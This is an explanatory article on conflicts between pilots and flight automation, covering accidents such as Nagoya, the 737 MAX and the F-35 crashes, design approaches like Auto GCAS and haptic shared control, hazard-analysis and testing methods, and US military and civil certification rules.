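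An emergency takeover works better if the pilot cannot cancel it by pushing on the controls and it lasts only 5 seconds. When the automation is right, the aircraft levels off. When it is wrong, the aircraft loses 10 of its 16 knots of margin above stall speed, and the pilot can still recover. But if the same false data immediately triggers another takeover, the aircraft stalls 3 seconds into the second one.

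The pilot's push is identical in both situations, so a rule that responds only to the push produces the same movement in both. Lowering the nose is fatal in one situation and raising it is fatal in the other, and a compromise only delays the outcome. A designer can improve on this by using other information, such as height and speed, to decide whose command should prevail, or by limiting what the pilot or the automation can do before the other can correct it. Auto GCAS uses both methods, while the redesigned MCAS compares its sensors' readings and limits its total effect.

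### What builds up, and what the pilot gets back

In the Nagoya, Cyclone and Hill F-35 crashes, something built up unseen, but the way to clear it differed. At Nagoya, the A300's crew still had to trim the stabilizer back after disconnecting the autopilot. Deselecting the flight director mode should have cleared the Cyclone's bias. The F-35's air-data corrections would have faded by themselves if new ones had not kept arriving.

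Clearing a software bias instantly can make the command jump. In the invented Cyclone example, the command after 16 seconds is 4 degrees nose-down with the cyclic fully back. If the bias disappears at that moment, the command jumps to 20 degrees nose-up. That may save a helicopter about to hit the water, but the same jump could be dangerous at low speed. A designer must choose how quickly the bias should fade, and limiting its size makes that choice less critical.

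An automated system's total authority matters more than its authority in a single activation. No single MCAS activation exceeded its limit, so a safety assessment has to consider the combined effect of repeated activations.

Whether a disconnect helps also depends on the state of the aircraft at handback. At Nagoya, alpha floor raised the thrust 8 seconds after the disconnect, less than half the time the crew needed to undo the trim. Auto GCAS returns an aircraft that is already clear of the terrain, and the X-62A's safety trips stabilize the aircraft before the safety pilot takes over. But Air France 447 was in level cruise when its autopilot disconnected, and the crew still stalled it within about a minute.

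That accident also shows a limit of arbitration, since the blocked airspeed probes affected both the automation and the pilots. On Lion Air 610, one faulty vane activated MCAS and also gave the captain a false stall warning and false airspeed. A rule for choosing between two controllers is of little use when the same fault gives both false information. Better warnings help only if they identify what is opposing the pilot and remain noticeable among the other warnings the fault sets off.

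### Matching authority to ability

Three years before Nagoya, Charles Billings of NASA's Ames Research Center proposed principles for cockpit automation in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991). He started from the principle that the pilot must be in command. To command effectively, the pilot must be involved, and to be involved, the pilot must be informed. The automation must therefore be predictable, and the pilot must be able to monitor it. The automation should also monitor the pilot, and each should have information about what the other intends.

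The requirement to share intent is especially relevant to these accidents. The A300's autopilot was carrying out a go-around while the crew was trying to land, and the system did not treat the first officer's sustained push as a sign that he had a different goal. In a later book, Billings attributed the main problems of aviation automation to its "complexity, coupling, autonomy, and opacity". The five-second reset on the 737 MAX is an example of coupling, because the pilot's own trimming allowed MCAS to start again.

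Billings's advice has influenced official guidance, but some of it is too general to prevent a conflict. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of its human factors design standard, cites Billings for the rule that designers should automate to support users, not because the technology is available. MCAS and the A300's automatic trim would both have satisfied that rule, because each had a sensible purpose. The conflicts arose from how the systems behaved when a pilot opposed them.

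*Towards a dynamic balance between humans and automation* (Flemisch, Heesen and colleagues, 2012) offers a more precise check on these rules. It distinguishes a controller's ability to do a task, its authority to do it, the control it actually exercises and its responsibility for the result, all of which should be consistent with each other. A system should not have authority to do what it cannot do reliably, and a person should not be responsible for something they cannot control.

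The check reveals mismatches in these cases. MCAS could trim repeatedly, but its ability to detect a high angle of attack depended on one vane. The Cyclone pilot was responsible for the flight path throughout the turn, although by the end full aft cyclic could not raise the nose enough. The X-62A's safety pilots were responsible for stopping the AI agent during dogfights, but would have had only about a second to do so at the closest passes.

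Ability also changes during a flight, which is why the "balance" in the paper's title is dynamic. Auto GCAS, for example, leaves authority with the pilot until there is almost no time left to avoid the ground, then takes it for a few seconds. The check is harder to apply when nobody can measure the pilot's ability directly. Auto GCAS acts on a prediction that the aircraft will hit the ground if nobody intervenes, without determining whether the pilot is conscious.

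*Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, a later chapter by Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, extends these ideas to autonomy and accountability. Both matter in the Cyclone case, where the Air Force blamed "excessive" pedal inputs although nobody had told pilots how much was excessive.

### Haptic shared control

Billings's principles require each controller to know what the other is doing, and touch is one way to convey this. In haptic shared control, the automation applies force to the same stick, wheel or pedal that the person is holding. The person feels what the automation is doing and can go along with it or push harder against it. The designer sets the automation's authority by choosing how strongly it pushes.

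In *Haptic shared control*, Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011) argue that this approach meets common design guidelines that the human should interact continuously with the automation and keep final authority. Their evidence comes mainly from driving. In the experiments they review, haptic guidance let people control vehicles more accurately with less effort and less visual attention. They found little evidence about long-term effects, such as whether people come to depend on the guidance.

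Stronger guidance is not always better. Zwaan, Petermeijer and Abbink (2019), in *Haptic shared steering control with an adaptive level of authority*, report that drivers prefer steering systems with low haptic authority, although more authority can improve performance. An earlier design tried to avoid this tradeoff by pushing harder the farther the car moved from the center of the lane. Many drivers are content to be somewhat off-center, so the design increased the forces between driver and automation and made drivers work harder.

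For example, suppose the system pushes with 5 newton-meters of torque for every meter the car is off-center. A driver who prefers to be 0.3 meters to one side has to resist 1.5 newton-meters. If the strength rises to 8 newton-meters per meter at that distance, the driver has to resist 2.4 newton-meters, even though the car is in no danger. Zwaan and colleagues instead based the system's authority on how soon the car would cross the lane line. A car that is 0.3 meters off-center but running parallel to the line is not about to cross it, so the system does not need to push harder.

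Two recent aircraft designs, Guardrails on the X-62A and the barrier function that Altunkaya and Özkol simulated, also do not intervene until danger is close, but they combine the pilot's and the automation's commands in software instead of through force on the stick. Adding a matching force could help pilots understand why the stick suddenly has less effect, but someone would have to test whether they would interpret the force correctly or just push harder.

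The A300 accident at Nagoya is a reason for caution about haptic feedback. The autopilot already shared the column with the pilot, yet the first officer could not tell from the force on the column that the stabilizer was moving. Haptic feedback can therefore mislead a pilot if the automation also moves a surface and the pilot cannot feel that movement through the stick.

The driving results may also not carry over to emergencies because they come from shared control. *A topology of shared control systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) defines this as congruent interaction on a task that either the human or the machine could perform alone under ideal conditions. A driver and a lane-keeping system usually agree about where the road goes, but the first officer and the autopilot at Nagoya had different goals. An F-35 pilot could not fly the aircraft without the control law. Haptic feedback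 could have revealed the conflict at Nagoya sooner, but it would not have resolved it.

### What military use changes

A fighter pilot can lose consciousness in a hard turn and may have nobody else aboard to take over. Automation that waits for the pilot to object cannot distinguish an unconscious pilot from one who is satisfied with what the aircraft is doing, because both may make no input. This is the best argument for letting software take control without permission, and Auto GCAS's record supports it.

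Military crews also fly close to the ground on purpose, which leaves less time to settle a conflict. At 540 knots, a fighter 200 feet above the ground that slips into a 5-degree descent hits the ground in about 2.5 seconds, so a flight director that disconnected after three seconds of opposition would act too late. Terrain-based prediction, as in Auto GCAS, suits such flying better than a shorter timer.

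Combat damage can cause a control law to move the aircraft opposite to the pilot's command, as the simplified dynamic-inversion equation from the F-35 section shows. Suppose an unstable aircraft is at an angle of attack of 20 degrees, which adds 20 degrees per second squared of nose-up acceleration. The pilot commands 10 nose-down, so the computer moves the tail to produce 30 nose-down. If damage has halved the tail's effect, the tail produces only 15, and the nose accelerates upward at 5 degrees per second squared while the pilot pushes the stick forward. Feedback from the aircraft's motion would correct some of this if the tail had enough travel left.

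Fixed limits are also less reliable when an aircraft is damaged, because a load limit that protects an intact wing may be too high for a damaged one. Neither the pilot nor the software should have authority in every case. A pilot who can see a hole in the wing may have better information than the software, but software that measures the aircraft's response may detect a loss of control power before the pilot does.

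Deliberate deception of the sensors is worse than an ordinary fault because redundancy offers less protection against it. Ice happened to affect several F-35 struts together, but an enemy transmitting false satellite-navigation signals is trying to mislead every receiver at once. Software that compares the receivers will find that they agree, so it needs a different kind of measurement, such as inertial navigation or a radar altimeter, to expose the deception.

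Shutting a system down when its data disagrees is also riskier in combat. An airliner can do without MCAS, but an enemy might disable a fighter's ground-collision protection during a low-level attack by making its position data look unreliable. The pilot at least needs to know that the protection is off.

### US military standards

The US Department of Defense made its long-standing specification for military flight controls inactive for new designs on 22 April 2008, when it issued *Flight Control Systems* (2008), numbered MIL-DTL-9490E. That version directs designers to an industry standard, whose current revision is SAE International's *AS94900A Vehicle Management Systems* (2018).

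MIL-DTL-9490E defines a flight control system to include everything that carries commands from the pilot "or other sources" to the devices that move the aircraft. An AI agent's commands would fit that description. But both documents are for piloted aircraft, so they fit an AI-flown F-16 with a pilot aboard better than an uncrewed wingman. The older document also excludes crew displays not dedicated to flight control, although several of these conflicts became dangerous partly because the crew had no useful display.

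*MIL-C-18244A(WEP)*, an earlier specification for automatic flight controls, already allowed pilots to override the autopilot without disconnecting it. After a pilot overpowered the autopilot, it was to return to its own reference attitude. The specification also made powered manual trim inoperative while the automatic system was engaged, which resembles the dead trim switches at Nagoya. It limited the jolt from switching to 0.05 g in pitch or 1 degree in roll, but only when the external guidance was sending no command, so the limit did not cover dangerous conflicts, which arise when there is a command to hand over.

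A separate handbook, MIL-HDBK-516, covers airworthiness, meaning whether a complete aircraft is safe to fly. Version D came out on 29 May 2026, according to *USAF Publishes MIL-HDBK-516D, Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (lesliehenry1, 2026), a post on the website of the consultancy Dayton Aerospace. Each criterion now consists of a standard and a method of compliance, which separates the checks needed before flight testing from those needed before operations. In *Preparing for MIL-HDBK-516D* (2025), Dayton Aerospace expected each standard to have a specific, measurable requirement and existing contracts to stay on version C, so both versions are likely to remain in use for years.

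The superseded *MIL-HDBK-516B w/Change 1* contains several criteria that bear directly on these accidents, though its wording should not be taken as that of version D:

| Criterion in version B | Bearing on control conflicts |
|---|---|
| 6.1.1.1: enough control power to handle trim failures and adverse surface positions | The pilot must be able to overcome a badly placed stabilizer |
| 6.1.2.2: no unsafe transients when modes engage or disengage | Covers the F-35's change to ground mode in the air |
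| 6.1.2.3: autonomous control must be stable under normal operating conditions | Leaves out damage and deception |
| 6.1.3.5: safe behavior when pilot and aircraft responses interact | Covers oscillations such as those after a bounced landing |

The control-power criterion comes closest to the limit Boeing later put on MCAS. The criterion on transients is easier to satisfy without solving the problem, because an autopilot can disconnect smoothly while the pilot is holding the elevator against a misplaced stabilizer. The danger appears only when the pilot relaxes or runs out of elevator, so the check has to follow a long override to detect it.

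Dayton Aerospace's *USAF Airworthiness Certification Library* includes an advisory the Air Force issued in October 2022 on using complex AI functions to support safety-critical functions. An advisory on AI does not replace a rule for what happens when a pilot grabs the stick, and that question is the same whether the opposing command comes from a neural network or a 1980s autopilot.

### "The pilot always wins"

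Pilots sometimes say the ideal arbitration rule is "the pilot always wins". This could mean that moving the stick always overrides the automation, or that the pilot can always switch the automation off, and the evidence for these two rules is very different.

A rule that the stick always prevails would have been dangerous in several of these cases. In the F-16 tests, the aircraft could lose hundreds of feet from a 0.3-second override. On the Voyager, a camera was moving the captain's stick. At Nagoya, the first officer overpowered the autopilot's elevator command for a while, which made the trim build up. The rule also doesn't help when two pilots disagree.

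A reliable off switch has a better record. It would have ended the conflicts at Nagoya and on the Cyclone if the pilots had used it early, and the cutout switches saved the Lion Air crew flying from Denpasar. However, an unconscious pilot cannot use one, and switching off an F-35's control law would make the aircraft impossible to fly.

NASA uses a more careful version of the principle for crewed spacecraft. Its standard NASA-STD-8719.29 requires that the crew be able to override higher-level automation, including mode changes and automatic aborts, when switching to manual control will not cause a catastrophe. NASA also requires that the crew be able to control the flight path manually, except during the climb through the atmosphere if the structural and thermal margins are too small for manual control to help.

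These exceptions depend on the state of the vehicle when control is handed back, which was also decisive in many of the aircraft accidents. A manufacturer could abuse them by treating every handover as too dangerous. The A300's exemption from the force disconnect covered go-arounds as well as automatic landings, which shows why each exception needs evidence specific to its mode and flight condition.

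The accident record makes the case for pilot authority look somewhat stronger than it is, because investigators write long reports when automation causes a crash and seldom when a protection prevents one. Auto GCAS is unusual in having a published count of saves, and its designers still let the pilot cancel a recovery.

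## How to test for control conflicts before service

In several of these accidents, the automation did what its designers had specified. The A300's autopilot flew a go-around, MCAS trimmed at the rate Boeing had chosen, and the Cyclone's flight controls met their specifications. But before the accidents, nobody had thoroughly tested what would happen if a pilot kept opposing the automation. The Cyclone's certification tests did not include long overrides, and Boeing had simulated the stabilizer moving, but without the false warnings that accompanied it on Lion Air 610.

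Testing each part separately cannot find control conflicts. An autopilot passes its test if it trims toward its target, and a pilot passes a check flight by pushing the column when the nose is too high. The aircraft goes out of trim only when both happen at once. Engineers can look for such combinations on paper or by computer, or observe pilots in a simulator.

### Listing unsafe actions with STPA

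Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which starts with who controls what. Traditional safety analysis mostly examines which components could fail and what would follow. Leveson explains in *STPA Handbook* that accidents can also come from unsafe interactions between components, "none of which may have failed". STPA therefore includes control conflicts and human decisions from the start, as *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) notes.

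The analyst first draws a diagram of the controllers, the commands each can give and the feedback each receives. The analyst then checks every command in the four ways that *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) sets out. A command may be dangerous if the controller gives it, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or gives it for too long or too short a time.

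Here are two lines of such an analysis for a pilot and an autopilot that share control of pitch:

| Command | Dangerous to give when | Dangerous to omit when | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot trims nose-up | Pilot is pushing the column forward | Autopilot is holding a heavy elevator load and may disconnect | Trim restarts just after the pilot has trimmed nose-down | Trim runs until the elevator can no longer balance it |
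| Pilot disconnects the autopilot | Nobody is ready to fly, as in an automatic landing in fog | Pilot is pushing against it | Stabilizer has already reached its limit | Does not apply to a single press |

The Nagoya accident fits four of these cells. MCAS's five-second reset matches the case in the "wrong time" column, except that MCAS trimmed nose-down instead of nose-up.

The analyst then asks how each dangerous command could come about. One regulator who tried the method phrased the question as "why would the controller believe it's a good idea" to give that command. At Nagoya, the autopilot trimmed nose-up because it did not treat the first officer's push as a sign that he had a different goal. The analyst can turn that answer into a requirement that automatic trim stop when a pilot keeps pushing against it. The analyst can write this requirement without estimating how often pilots push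 against autopilots.

An analyst who examines commands one at a time can miss a danger that arises only when commands are combined. Ten commands that a controller can either give or not give produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, before considering their order. Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), in *Defining collaborative control interactions using systems theory*, laid the groundwork for analyzing teams of people and machines that share control. Kopeikin (2024) developed this into STPA-Teaming, a method that uses an algorithm to keep the number of combinations manageable.

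The method looks for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. A gap occurs when each of two pilots thinks the other is flying, and an overlap occurs when both move their sticks at once. A transfer can go wrong if one controller lets go before the other takes over, as could happen when a pilot takes an F-16 back from an AI agent. Kopeikin applied the method to a crewed aircraft working with uncrewed ones and found causes of accidents that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. The result is promising, but Kopeikin developed the method, and another team might not find the same causes.

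A related method, STPA-Coordination, has already been used on military drones. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* applies it to a certification program at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, where observers had recorded unclear roles and mismatched intentions between operators and drones.

### What regulators made of it

In an evaluation sponsored by the FAA, about 20 of its specialists and others from EASA, NASA, Brazil's aviation authority and the International Civil Aviation Organization learned System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Thomas and Van Houdt (2024), in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, report that the participants used it to analyze real systems that had already been through standard safety assessment. They then compared their findings with problems that had appeared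 in service, which neither they nor the original teams had known about. The participants found real flaws that the original teams had overlooked.

Most participants also believed that STPA would have caught the 737 MAX's problems more reliably than current methods. This is weaker evidence, because they already knew what had gone wrong, and some had missed part of the discussion of the accidents. Another reason for caution is that Thomas co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*. The comparison with unknown service problems is more convincing, although the evaluation tested STPA only in a workshop with expert trainers, which is easier than a full certification project.

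Thomas and Van Houdt also identify a problem with incentives. A manufacturer that uses a stronger method may find new hazards, and reporting them to the regulator could delay certification. Its competitors, using the older methods, would have nothing to report. The FAA had no guidance in 2024 on submitting an STPA-based assessment, so manufacturers had little reason to volunteer one.

STPA also depends on what the analyst knows to include in the diagram, and one who did not know that the Cyclone's command model could accumulate a bias would have left that out. Even so, the "wrong duration" column would have prompted the analyst to ask what happens if a pilot overrides the flight director for 20 seconds, and a simulator run could have shown the result. STPA helps analysts find such questions, but it cannot predict how many pilots will take the dangerous action or how long they will take to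 stop.

### Searching for mode confusion

Pilots often work against the automation because they think it is in a different mode. Model checking can find some of these misunderstandings. Engineers describe the automation as a list of states and rules for moving between them, then describe what a pilot would reasonably believe about the automation in the same way. A computer tries every possible order of events and reports any that lead to a mismatch between the two descriptions.

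*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) demonstrated this on a problem from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One crew was climbing to 5,000 feet with the autopilot set to level off there. Shortly after 4,000 feet, the autopilot entered its altitude-capture mode, which begins the leveling-off. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the climb rate. This canceled the capture, and the aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet per minute before leveling off at about 5,500 feet.

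Rushby needed only three variables: the autopilot's pitch mode, whether the capture was armed, and whether the pilot believed the aircraft would level off. The program found the problem in 0.24 seconds, in three steps:

| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed? | Will it level off? | Pilot's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms the capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
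| Aircraft nears the altitude | Altitude capture | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | No | Yes |

The program was even more useful for checking the repair. Leveson and Palmer had analyzed the same case by hand and suggested keeping the capture armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. When Rushby made that change in the model, the program found that selecting altitude hold during the climb would now disarm the capture without the pilot expecting it. A second change fixed that, but the program then found that a pilot who pressed the capture button again to cancel the capture might see the aircraft level off anyway. After a third change, the program checked every reachable state and found no more disagreements.

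A300 crews might reasonably have believed that pressing the land-mode button cancels go-around mode, and that pushing hard enough on the control column switches the autopilot off. Both beliefs were false in go-around mode. If someone had included them in a similar model of the A300, a model checker would have found the exceptions within seconds.

The approach can only test a belief that someone has already thought of. Rushby also acknowledges that it does not cover a pilot who knows the rule but is too busy to recall it. His model ignores speeds, forces and exact heights, which makes the search quick, but it would not show a stabilizer gradually moving until the elevator can no longer balance it. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines model checking with a simulation that runs through time, which can address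 part of that problem.

### Conflicts as deadlocks

*Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation* (Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, 2014) uses a different kind of model, which does not require a full description of the pilot's beliefs. A Petri net is a diagram of places joined by transitions. Tokens mark which places are occupied, and a transition can happen only if every place leading into it has a token.

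Suppose one token stands for what the autopilot is doing and another for what the pilot thinks it is doing. Both start in "level flight". If the pilot selects a climb, both tokens move to "climb". But if the autopilot starts climbing by itself and the pilot misses the change, only the autopilot's token moves. The pilot's next planned action needs both tokens in "level flight", so it can't happen. The net is then deadlocked, and the computer can detect that without any programmed knowledge of flying.

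The paper describes three patterns that produce these deadlocks, and each resembles one of the accidents. The automation may change state by itself, as the F-35's did when it entered ground mode in the air. It may cancel what the pilot does, as on Qantas 72. Or an action may have a side effect, as when a 737 MAX pilot's use of the trim switch also reset MCAS. An earlier paper by Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, *What the heck is it doing?*, modeled two real conflicts in the same way.

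Pizziol and colleagues then designed an autopilot, used the method to find three conflicts in it, and had ten light-aircraft pilots face all three in a moving simulator. The pilots knew the purpose of the experiment. They had learned the autopilot's logic well enough to recite it, and they had experienced and recovered from the critical situations during an hour of training.

In the first conflict, air traffic control told the pilot to level off because another aircraft was 600 feet above. The autopilot began to level off, but the speed was close to the limit, so it climbed at 1,000 feet per minute to slow down. One pilot avoided the conflict by reducing speed early. Seven of the other nine never noticed the climb, and eight went more than 100 feet too high, which broke the required separation. (The paper's abstract says that eight did not notice, but its table shows that one of them did.)

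In the second, a tailwind gust caused a brief overspeed, and the autopilot disconnected just before it was due to level off. The overspeed alarm silenced the disconnect alarm, much as the stall warning silenced the "dual input" voice on AirAsia 8501. All ten pilots noticed, and seven leveled off in time.

In the third, the autopilot stopped the descent because the speed was too high. Eight of the nine pilots who faced this conflict noticed it, but only one solved it. Only one pilot said he had understood what the autopilot was doing, and the others thought it had failed.

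The formal method treated the three conflicts as equivalent, but the pilots found them very different. They missed the first during a busy climb and caught the second because they were watching the altimeter as they approached their target altitude. Every pilot met the conflicts in the same order, so the experiment could not fully separate the effects of workload from those of the conflicts themselves. The formal method is also not guaranteed to find every conflict in a design.

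The reaction times are the most useful result for certification. In the second conflict, the pilots took between 3 and 37 seconds to make their first relevant response. Only one of the ten responded within the four seconds that FAA guidance had allowed. Airline pilots might respond faster because they have more experience with automation, but they would not normally have rehearsed the same failure that day.

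### The robot that kept driving home

Some of the same researchers studied people who notice a conflict but do not understand it. In *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions* (2012), Dehais, Causse and colleagues asked 13 people to drive a ground robot up to a target and read the messages on it. While each person was steering, the experimenter triggered a low-battery event that set the robot to return to base. Moving the joystick overrode the return, but the robot resumed it as soon as the person let go. The A300's torque limiter had a similar rule.

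The right response was to let the robot go. The participants had learned this and practiced the situation once, and three changes on the screen indicated what was happening. Nine of the 13 still kept trying to read the target. The robot's behavior surprised them, and they said they had noticed none of the changes. Eye tracking confirmed that none of the nine looked at the battery indicator. They spent 95% of the time looking at the video from the robot's camera, compared with 82% for the four who let the robot go. Their heart rate averaged about 17 beats per minute above resting level, compared with 3 for the other four.

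A brighter battery light might not have helped people who never looked at it. In *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011) instead interrupted the video people were watching. The video disappeared for one second, an explanation of the robot's behavior replaced it for three seconds, and then the video returned with the explanation overlaid. Ten of the 11 people who saw this let the robot go home, whereas eight of the 12 people who had no interruption persisted. The eleventh person who saw the explanation understood the problem but thought there was enough power left to continue.

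A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, even in groups this small. But the robot stopped while the explanation was on the screen, which an airplane cannot do in flight. Removing a pilot's main display near the ground could by itself cause an accident. A safer version might put the explanation where the pilot is already looking, but it would need testing to see whether it still works without removing anything. The two robot studies used the same equipment and scenario, and may have shared some participants, so they should not count as fully independent evidence.

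### Trials that could catch a conflict

These experiments suggest how to run a trial for a new aircraft. The pilots should resemble the people who will fly it, including some with little experience and some trained at other airlines or squadrons. They should not know which fault is coming or when. The simulator has to produce every warning the fault would trigger in flight, and the crew needs ordinary work to do, such as radio calls and checklists.

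A crew can be surprised by a particular conflict only once, which makes these trials expensive. A trial with ten crews has an 89% chance of revealing a problem that one crew in five mishandles (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If one crew in a hundred mishandles it, the chance is only about 10%. Trials with people are therefore good at finding common misunderstandings but cannot show that rare ones are absent. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* that new ways of dividing control in electric aircraft need a larger body of "relevant, reproducible research".

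Testers should record at least five things. China Airlines 140 shows why no single one is enough:

| Measure | What to record | China Airlines 140 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | First remark or action that shows the crew knows something is opposing them | Unclear; the crew may never have noticed the moving stabilizer |
| Time to end the conflict | When only one controller is still commanding | 31 seconds |
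| Opposing input | How far and how long each controller moves the surfaces against the other | Elevators reached 8.5 degrees nose-down, stabilizer 12.3 degrees nose-up |
| Height lost | Lowest point compared with the intended path | Misleading, because the crew wanted to descend |
| Remaining control travel | How much more the pilot can command when the conflict ends | Too little to keep the nose down when thrust increased |

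The remaining control travel shows that the first officer disconnected too late. If testers had recorded only the time to disconnect, he would have appeared to solve the problem in half a minute. Reaction time can also mislead. In the Toulouse pilots' second conflict, two who first responded after six and nine seconds failed, while one who took 26 seconds succeeded.

The trials also need cases where the automation is right and the pilot is wrong, as well as ordinary flights where nothing is wrong, like those in the nuisance testing of Auto GCAS. Otherwise, a design that disconnects at the slightest touch would score very well.

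### A test matrix

A tester could vary who is wrong, how long the override lasts, the automation's mode, the height, the sensor fault and whether the conflict repeats. The following matrix shows some of the combinations and the accidents or flaws they would probably have exposed:

| Who is wrong | Duration | Mode or control law | Height | Sensor fault | Repeats? | Would have exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
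| Neither; goals differ | 3 seconds | Cruise | High | None | No | None of these cases |
| Neither; goals differ | 30 seconds | Go-around | Low | None | No | China Airlines 140 |
| Neither; goals differ | Up to 20 seconds, on several controls | Airspeed hold | Low | None | No | Cyclone |
| Automation | Short bursts of opposing trim | Autopilot off, flaps up | Any | One vane reads high | Yes | 737 MAX |
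| Automation | 2 to 3 seconds | Normal law | Cruise | One unit sends spikes | Yes | Qantas 72 |
| Automation | 3 seconds | Switching between air and ground | Runway | None | Yes | F-35 at Eglin |
| Automation | Until ejection | Ground mode in the air | Low | All valid wheel sensors wrong | No | F-35 at Eielson |
| One of two pilots | Over a minute | Alternate law, stalled | High | None | No | AirAsia 8501 |
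| Pilot | 0.3 seconds | Automatic recovery | Low | None | No | F-16 override rule, which the 1998 tests did catch |

The kind of test in the first row is the easiest to run, but it would have found none of these problems. The other tests need a longer override, a particular mode, a fault or repetition, and usually more than one of these conditions.

Choosing the right combinations to test is much easier after the accidents. Three options for who is wrong, three durations, five modes, two heights, three kinds of sensor fault and a choice of one conflict or several give 540 combinations. Testing each with ten new crews would take 5,400 crews. A computer with a simulated pilot could run all 540 in nine hours, at one minute per run.

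Even that might miss a fault that depends on exact timing. On Qantas 72, the failure required a second spike at the moment the computers took an unchecked average. Suppose a spike lasts a tenth of a second and comes at a random time within a ten-second period. It would coincide with that moment about once in 100 runs, so engineers would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure, which is practical in simulation but not in flight.

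The simulated pilot can be simple. One version could push steadily, another could trim in short bursts, as happened on Lion Air 610, and a third could do nothing for 20 seconds. These runs are meant to find combinations that leave too little height or control travel. Real crews can then fly the worst ones in a full simulator, and their behavior may suggest new versions of the simulated pilot.

Flight tests are still necessary because a simulator reproduces only what its builders knew about the aircraft, as the F-35 crash at Eglin showed. A flight test can check the simulator's model at a safe altitude without repeating the accident.

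In the earlier invented example of runaway trim, each second of override used half a degree of the elevator's 15 degrees. A test pilot at 15,000 feet could oppose the autopilot for 3 seconds, then 6, then 12, and expect to use 1.5, 3 and 6 degrees. If the second run used 5 degrees instead of 3, the engineers would stop and correct the model before trying the third. If all three runs matched the predictions, the engineers would have better reason to trust the simulator's prediction for 30 seconds at 1,000 feet, a test nobody should fly in a real aircraft.

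### What US law requires for airliners

The NTSB criticized the assumptions about pilots behind MCAS in 2019, and Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, as Elias (2021) recounts in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. According to the Office of Senator Cantwell's *Division V*, a summary of the law, several sections bear directly on control conflicts:

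- Section 105 requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that move the flight controls without direct pilot input.
- Section 106 stops the FAA from delegating work on critical features such as flight controls until it has checked the assumptions about human behavior.
- Section 115 requires safety assessments of significant changes to existing airliner designs to consider "realistic pilot response times".
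- Section 119 orders an expert review of those times. Once the FAA has issued rules in response, it may not certify an airliner unless the manufacturer has used realistic assumptions.
- Section 128 requires pilots with different levels of experience, from US and foreign airlines, to evaluate airplanes during certification.

These sections address much of what went wrong with MCAS. Boeing would have had to disclose it, the FAA would have had to check how quickly pilots were supposed to respond, and ordinary airline pilots would have flown the aircraft. However, the summary does not define a realistic response time, and the Toulouse results suggest that a single number would be unsuitable. If responses to the same event range from 3 to 37 seconds, a manufacturer should have to show that slow pilots can also control the aircraft.

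The FAA has carried out the law in stages. It issued interim policy on the disclosures in November 2023, then another notice, *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information by Applicants*. The US Department of Transportation reports that the FAA also completed a preliminary review of its rules, guidance and assumptions about pilot response to decide what to change first. The FAA proposed new requirements for airliner safety assessments and finalized them in August 2024.

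These requirements apply only to large airplanes and let manufacturers choose their methods. A manufacturer can comply without using STPA or a model checker, and without testing a 30-second override in every mode.

### What the Pentagon requires

Military programs have traditionally ranked hazards on a matrix of severity and likelihood. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021) criticizes this approach for overlooking hazards that nobody can quantify, which may then go unnoticed until an accident. The Cyclone's hidden bias was one such hazard, though in another country's military.

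In December 2024, the Defense Department issued DoD Manual 5000.101 on operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Ordinary military users operate the equipment in operational tests, so these tests are a natural place to stage unannounced conflicts between a squadron pilot and an AI agent. But they tend to come late in a program, when changing the arbitration rule is expensive, so testers also have to stage conflicts during development if the results are to influence the design.

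Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, mainly covers weapons that can select and engage targets. The 2023 version requires realistic testing of these weapons, and controls that show operators the system's status and give them clear procedures for switching functions on and off. An AI agent that only flies an F-16 is not an autonomous weapon, even if a pilot struggles to take back control from it. If the same agent could also choose a target and fire at it, the directive would apply, and a failed takeover could leave the pilot unable to stop an attack.

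The department has fewer people to check this work than it did when it wrote the manual. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office that oversees operational testing to cut its staff from 94 people to 46. The military services run most of the tests and can still include control conflicts. But the office reviews their test plans, and with half the staff it is less likely to notice that a plan doesn't test what happens when the pilot grabs the stick.
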